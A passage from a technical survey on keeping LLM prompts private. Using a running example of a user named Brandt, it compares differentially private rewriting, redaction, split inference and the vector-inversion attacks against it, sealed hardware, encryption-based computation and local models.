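Rewriting can preserve a text's topic but lose its purpose. Arnold (2026) examined this in *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, using 9,691 web documents, from personal blogs to legal terms. The GPT-2 paraphraser and DP-MLM rewrote the documents at privacy budgets of 10 to 250 per token, and Arnold counted how often 67 grammatical features appeared before and after.

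Both methods removed many personal pronouns, direct questions and words for time and place. The rewritten texts were more impersonal and less persuasive, and read more like reports. DP-MLM stayed closer to the originals, shifting about half as far towards impersonal prose as the paraphraser did. The paraphraser used words such as "since" and "whereas" up to about 2.5 times as often as people did.

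The paraphraser's style did not return to normal as the budget grew, which Arnold attributes to its training on a narrow set of paraphrases. This fits the audit's finding that the budget had no effect on its output. The study did not test either model without DP sampling, so it cannot separate the changes caused by privacy noise from those caused by the models themselves.

An earlier study, *Inspecting the Representation Manifold of Differentially-Private Text* (Arnold, 2025), offers a reason for DP-MLM's advantage. A paraphraser writes from left to right, so when the noise produces an odd word, the model has to continue from it, and the errors build up. DP-MLM always has the original sentence to refer to. In one example, a man accuses his brother of distorting his evidence. At $\varepsilon = 100$, DP-Prompt turned this into a story about a witness whose pregnant wife had left him, while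 DP-MLM kept the accusation but changed the brother to a nephew.

Brandt's prompt has six first-person pronouns in 40 words, and its purpose is to persuade someone. A version that described tenants and late rent would stay on topic, but the model might not write a letter in response.

### One method for every prompt

Ganesh and colleagues argued in October 2026 that no single method can protect every kind of prompt. They looked for papers on prompt privacy among 228 works cited in recent surveys and found 31. More than three quarters of these proposed a method for all uses of language models, and more than half did not discuss how it might fail. They also found 11 public tools, all for general chatbot use and none using DP. Nearly half ran a model locally, and the others used redaction or sealed hardware. The tools are a small sample from a software list and web searches, so they are weak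 evidence of what companies use internally.

Ganesh and colleagues start from the idea that privacy depends on context. A patient may want a doctor, but not an advertiser, to know about a prescription, even though the words are the same. DP needs a unit to protect and a measure of similarity that stay the same for every reader and purpose. A tool could let users specify what matters in each situation, but the more adaptable it is, the more its users have to understand about privacy. Ganesh and colleagues therefore expect a lasting conflict between making tools easy to use and making them suit every purpose.

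The paper illustrates this with three invented users. Tao wants quick, accurate help with casual emails, so redaction may be enough. Sasha handles confidential company documents, for which redaction leaks too much and differential privacy is too damaging. Avery wants a rough marathon plan without getting targeted ads, and could accept some noise. Brandt fits none of these cases, because she needs her request to stay exact and wants to hide an illness.

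Their claim that language has no universal unit of sensitive information is slightly too strong, because some parts of a prompt have an obvious one. A salary is one number, and metric noise can protect it. Brandt's illness is harder to protect, because the name of the medicine, the word "doctor" and a later remark about side effects can all point to it.

Defenders of DP can reply that only a worst-case bound holds against an unknown attacker. TeDA measured two ways of reading a rewritten text, and later models may be better at it. Unlike a recovery rate or an author score, a correct DP bound would still hold against those models, even if the attacker also had information from elsewhere.

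However, the bound is useful only if it is small. For an attacker who starts with an even guess between two prompts to become no more than 75% certain, the budget for the whole prompt can be at most $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. None of the six audited methods produces a usable request at that level, and at a budget of 1,000 the bound rules out no realistic attack. The reply therefore supports DP for single numbers and for statistics about many people, but not for Brandt's whole prompt.

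Ganesh and colleagues themselves consider another objection, that an imperfect default may be better than none because people who have to pick a different tool for each task may end up using nothing. They answer that a general tool can make users feel safe and share more than they otherwise would. This is plausible, but the researchers do not measure it.

The redaction tool that Agyemang and colleagues tested left 12% of people's names in the text, so users would have to type more than eight times as many names before the provider saw more of them than without the tool. Redaction usually misses illnesses described in ordinary words, so any extra sharing about them reduces privacy. Removing names and card numbers by default is therefore worthwhile if users also see a notice, before they press send, that the provider can read everything else.

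## Keeping the words off the server, 2024 to 2026

Even after careful redaction, a provider can read most of a prompt. Other methods send no readable text to the provider at all. They differ in what they hide, whom Brandt would have to trust and what they cost:

| Method | What the provider receives | What the user must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split inference | Vectors computed from the prompt | That nobody can turn the vectors back into text | Some computing on the device, and worse answers if it adds noise |
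| Sealed hardware | Encrypted text that only a protected part of the server can open | The chip maker and the software inside | Special servers, often slower ones |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted numbers | The mathematics | Extreme slowness |
| Multi-party computation | Meaningless pieces of numbers, spread over several servers | That the servers do not pool their pieces | Extreme slowness and heavy network traffic |
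| Local model | Nothing | The user's own device and software | A smaller model |

### Splitting the model between two computers

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of vectors into another. In split inference, Brandt's device runs the first few layers and sends the resulting vectors to the provider, which runs the rest. The text stays on the device, which does only a small part of the computation.

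An attacker can still recover most of the words from the vectors. Each vector depends on all the text up to that point, but mainly on the token at its own position. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, compared a sentence about a dog on the floor with the same sentence about a cat. After the first layer, the vectors differed far more at the animal's position than at any later one. An attacker can therefore run other texts through the same layers, record which token produced which vector, and train a classifier to predict the token from its vector. With unlimited queries, this attack was over 90% accurate, even when the training texts came from a different source than the prompts. With few queries and no training texts, a different attack was usually over 50% accurate.

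In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) tried noise as a defence. They split LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, after four of its 32 layers. The table shows how many tokens of airline reviews an attacker recovered, and the model's perplexity, which measures its prediction error. A perplexity of 18 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

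| Gaussian noise (standard deviation) | Tokens recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 18 |
| 0.1 | 83% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 79% | 75 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 2,958 |
| 1.0 | 2% | 6,961 |

The model becomes useless before the text becomes private. At a noise level of 0.2, perplexity has quadrupled, while the attacker has lost only five percentage points. The exact figures are uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper, also with airline reviews and a noise level of 0.5, gives 17% instead of 31%. Perplexity was above 2,500 in that comparison too.

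Running more layers on the device hardly helps. Without added noise, the attacker recovered 85% of the tokens in medical text when the device ran four layers, and 81% when it ran 16, half the model.

Recovery depends much more on the kind of text. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) split GPT-2 in the middle and ran the same attack on three collections. It recovered every token of a set of synthetic clinical notes, 65% of source code and 63% of Wikipedia text. Always guessing the most common token would have been right 6%, 20% and 3% of the time, respectively. The clinical notes were built from templates, so real medical records would probably be harder to recover.

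A stronger attack tries several candidates for each token and keeps those whose vectors fit best. It recovered 94% of the Wikipedia tokens but reproduced only 14% of the 32-token passages without a mistake, about what you would expect if each token had an independent 6% chance of error. In a 40-token prompt, the attack would make two or three mistakes, and the provider could still read about Brandt's rent and her prescription.

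Politis and Pappas also tested a defence that blends each vector with a decoy from an earlier batch of text. The attacker still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens and about half to two thirds of the names, although it got at most 1.5% of the passages exactly right.

### Making the vectors harder to read

Noorbakhsh and colleagues propose a defence that compresses the vectors instead of adding noise. After each layer on the device, a small network called a privacy adapter reduces every vector from 4,096 numbers to as few as 256, then expands it again. They train the adapters against an attacker that tries to identify the tokens, while keeping the model's predictions as good as possible.

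The adapter has to replace the vector. If it only adds a small computed correction, an attacker can usually recover the original vector. In a test of such corrections, the share of tokens recovered by the attacker used in training fell to about 50%, but a newly trained attacker recovered over 85%.

With the compressing adapters, the attacker used in training recovered about 51% of the tokens, and a new attacker recovered 54% to 63%. The delay grew by less than 9%. Perplexity rose from 8 to 12 on legal documents and from 34 to 90 on airline reviews.

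The accompanying theorem guarantees little privacy, because it limits leakage only to the number of bits the compressed vector can hold. Identifying one of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens takes 15 bits, and the vector's 256 numbers can hold many more than that. The evidence that the adapters protect the text is therefore that attacks on them failed, as it is for methods that have no theorem.

Gu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference*, use DP noise and help the server's model cope with it. Their system, DEL, has three steps:

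1. The device looks up each token's embedding and compresses it, for example from 4,096 numbers to 128.
2. It replaces each number with one of a few fixed levels, chosen at random. If the levels are −0.5 and 0.5, a value of 0.05 becomes 0.5 with probability 55% and −0.5 with probability 45%, so the average is still 0.05.
3. The server expands the vectors and puts a soft prompt of 100 vectors in front of them. The provider has trained this soft prompt on noisy text, and can use public text for that instead of private records.

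The soft prompt lowered the perplexity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Wikipedia text from 2,739 to 17.

These figures are for a privacy budget of μ = 52. On this scale, telling two inputs apart is as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. Curves that far apart practically don't overlap, so the formal guarantee gives practically no protection, as with the huge values of ε in earlier sections.

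Gu and colleagues also tested an attack that picked the vocabulary entry most similar to each noisy vector. When it recovered 10% of the tokens, the model's continuations of Wikipedia text scored 0.72 for coherence, compared with 0.77 without protection. When it recovered 2%, the continuations scored 0.56. A better attack might recover more tokens.

*DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) shows how large that difference can be. It tests an attack on nine defences that disguise text or vectors. Like earlier attacks, this one trains on vectors whose words are known. It also trains on captured vectors whose words are unknown, which a provider has plenty of. The attack masks parts of these vectors and learns to give consistent answers anyway.

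One of the defences, ObfusLM, secretly renumbers the vocabulary and mixes the embeddings of several tokens. The new attack recovered 73.5% of the tokens in film reviews, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier one. In a medical question, it changed a patient's "major depressive disorder" to a minor one but recovered the name of the antidepressant correctly. Some DP noise methods withstood the attack and still allowed simple classification of sentences. But when the task was to generate text, Huang and colleagues found that the defences either left the words recoverable or ruined the output.

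Another approach is to retrain the server's model to work without the individual tokens. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026), the device averages the vectors of every four tokens, adds noise and sends the result. On medical and legal questions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right 73% of the time, compared with 93% without noise and 28% with noise on each word. The noise lowered accuracy from 95% to 90% on the legal questions, but from 93% to 59% on one set of medical diagnoses.

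In a printed example, an attacker reconstructed a 27-year-old man with chronic pancreatitis as a 28-year-old woman with asthma, but recovered the closing question about the likely diagnosis word for word. That would suit Brandt if her request were as standard as this question. However, her request includes the detail "two more weeks", which the noise could change along with the illness.

### Sealed hardware

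Sealed hardware, or a trusted execution environment, lets the server process the exact prompt while keeping its operator out. The processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and encrypts the memory it uses. Before sending anything, the user's device checks the server through remote attestation, which Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), in *SpliTEE*, describe roughly as follows:

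1. The sealed hardware computes a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the program it is running.
2. It signs the hash.
3. The user's device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against that of the program it expects.

Brandt's device can then encrypt her prompt so that only the sealed program can decrypt it. The operator sees neither the prompt nor the numbers the model computes from it. It still sees which account or address connects, when, and roughly how much data passes. Attestation confirms only which program is running, so someone has to inspect the code to make sure it does not save prompts or send them elsewhere.

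Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone, and publishes the server software so that outsiders can inspect it. The phone sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple says the servers delete the request after answering and its staff cannot read it. Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing followed in 2025 with similar aims. These services protect only features of the companies' own products, so they would not help Brandt with an ordinary chat service from another company.

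Sealed hardware can leak as well. Other software on the machine may be able to infer some information from side channels, such as timing or patterns of memory use. In 2025, researchers attached inexpensive equipment to servers' memory and extracted secret keys, including keys for attestation. An operator with an attestation key could make an unsealed computer pass the check. The attack requires physical access, so a stranger on the internet couldn't carry it out, but the company that runs the data centre could. Brandt would therefore still have to trust that company not to tamper with its machines.

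The other drawback is speed. In tests with Intel's sealed hardware and a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, answers took 14 times as long as on an unsealed graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for running language models. The same computer's main processor took 13 times as long without sealing, so most of the delay came from not using a GPU. Nvidia sells GPUs with a sealed mode, but Batan Arachchige and colleagues object that few specifications are public and that, according to some sources, the GPU's memory is not encrypted.

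### Noise that the server can take out again

SpliTEE combines sealed hardware with an ordinary GPU that the operator can watch. The sealed processor runs the model but hands most of the large multiplications to the GPU. To hide a vector $x$, it first adds random noise $\eta$. When the GPU has multiplied the noisy vector by a matrix $W$, the sealed processor removes the effect of the noise:

$$W(x+\eta)-W\eta=Wx.$$

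With single numbers, let $W=3$, $x=2$ and $\eta=50$. The GPU receives 52 and returns 156. The sealed processor subtracts 150, which it calculated in advance, to get the correct result, 6. DP rewriting cannot subtract its noise, because the noise has to stay in the text the model reads.

The noise cannot be arbitrarily large, because computers store a limited number of digits and rounding would erase the true value. At $\varepsilon=1$, 84 of 100 answers were identical to the unprotected ones, and at $\varepsilon=10$ all 100 were. Answers took 8.4 times as long as on an open GPU, compared with 14 times as long when everything ran inside the sealed processor.

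An older system, Slalom, masks the vectors with random whole numbers, like a one-time pad. This hides them better than limited noise can, but it requires rounding the model's numbers. Batan Arachchige and colleagues adapted Slalom to language models, but their version was slower than SpliTEE, and none of its 100 answers matched the originals.

They also trained a language model to rebuild prompts from what the GPU receives. Without noise, the rebuilt prompts were about 80% similar in meaning to the originals. At $\varepsilon=1$ the similarity was about 5%, and the rebuilt prompts shared fewer words with the originals than unrelated prompts share with each other. Asking GPT-5.4 to repair them did not help.

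The budget of $\varepsilon=1$ covers only one token in one multiplication, so the formal guarantee is much weaker than it looks. For $n$ tokens, the stated guarantee is $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, on the same scale as μ. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee should also account for every multiplication in every layer, for every token the model writes, but they leave these out because the noise would otherwise be overwhelming.

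The model has 169 such multiplications. If each uses fresh noise, one pass over a 40-token prompt could bring the total to

$$\sqrt{40\times169}\approx82,$$

which is even larger than DEL's 52. The attacks give a more favourable picture, because they still failed at $\varepsilon=1{,}000$ and succeeded only at 2,500. But each attack used vectors from a single layer, and an operator could combine all 28.

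### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the server's hardware, because the server calculates with encrypted numbers and never decrypts them. In a toy version, Brandt's device encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. This turns 2 into 8 and 4 into 31. The server multiplies 8 by 31 and keeps the remainder, 17. The device decrypts the result by raising 17 to a secret power, 7, and keeping the remainder, 8, which is the product of 2 and 4. A code this small is easy to break. Practical schemes use far larger numbers, add randomness and allow addition as well as multiplication.

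Multi-party computation spreads the work over several servers. Suppose the device splits Brandt's salary of 80,000 into 512,309 and −432,309 and sends one piece to each of two servers. To triple the salary, each server triples its own piece, and the device adds the results, 1,536,927 and −1,296,927, to get 240,000. In a real system, each piece alone is completely random, so neither server learns the salary unless they combine their pieces. Multiplying two secret numbers is harder and requires the servers to exchange messages, and a language model does such multiplications constantly.

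Both methods can hide everything about a prompt except its approximate length, without changing a word of it. However, Noorbakhsh and colleagues cite 14 minutes per token for cryptographic methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. At that rate, a 150-token letter would take 35 hours. The figure comes from earlier work, so newer systems may be faster. But a chat service that writes 20 tokens a second is almost 17,000 times as fast, and its model is probably much larger.

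### Running the model at home

A local model sends nothing to the provider, which is why local routing accounted for so much of the privacy protection in the tests of LLM-Redactor. The drawback is lower quality, because the owners of the strongest models keep the weights secret and nobody else can run them.

How much this matters depends on the task. In tests by Gu and colleagues, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.77 for coherence when continuing Wikipedia text, and a Qwen model with 72 billion scored 0.80. The gap between a very small local model and a hosted one was far wider on the school mathematics problems used to test ADLER. Both small and large models have improved since then. Brandt's letter is closer to the Wikipedia task, so a local model could probably write it well enough.

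Gu and colleagues also tested InferDPT, in which a local model repairs the hosted model's reply to a scrambled prompt. With Llama 2 as the local model, the result scored about 0.74, slightly below the 0.77 Llama 2 scored alone. For this kind of writing, sending the scrambled prompt to the hosted model had no measurable benefit.

A prompt can still leak from the user's own computer. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) ran models with 4 to 14 billion parameters (files of about 3 to 9 GB). They put a random marker into each prompt and later searched the computer for it. In the default installation they tested, LM Studio, a popular program for running local models, wrote prompts to an unencrypted log file, where they remained days later. After switching off the logging setting and restarting the program, they found no new copies on disk. They found no copies on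 disk from Ollama, a similar program, and saw neither program send prompts over the network.

Prompts also stayed in working memory. After 12 people had used the same server process in turn, Ibrahim and colleagues recovered prompts from 11 of them. Clearing some of the memory after use removed 69% of the recoverable text, but prompts from 11 people remained. Once the server program had closed, they found nothing in the memory areas they examined. Brandt can reduce both risks by switching off the log and quitting the program when she has her letter. These steps matter mainly if other software on her account is malicious and could read the log or search the memory.

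A housing charity that runs one local server for all its caseworkers can also expose one caseworker's prompts to another. llama.cpp, the software that many local programs use to run models, has an optional function that saves conversations. With it on, one user with a valid key could load another user's saved conversation in all 200 attempts. Even with it off, a user could tell from the response time whether the server had recently processed a prompt with a particular beginning. In July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues also counted 32,723 Ollama servers that anyone could reach over the internet.
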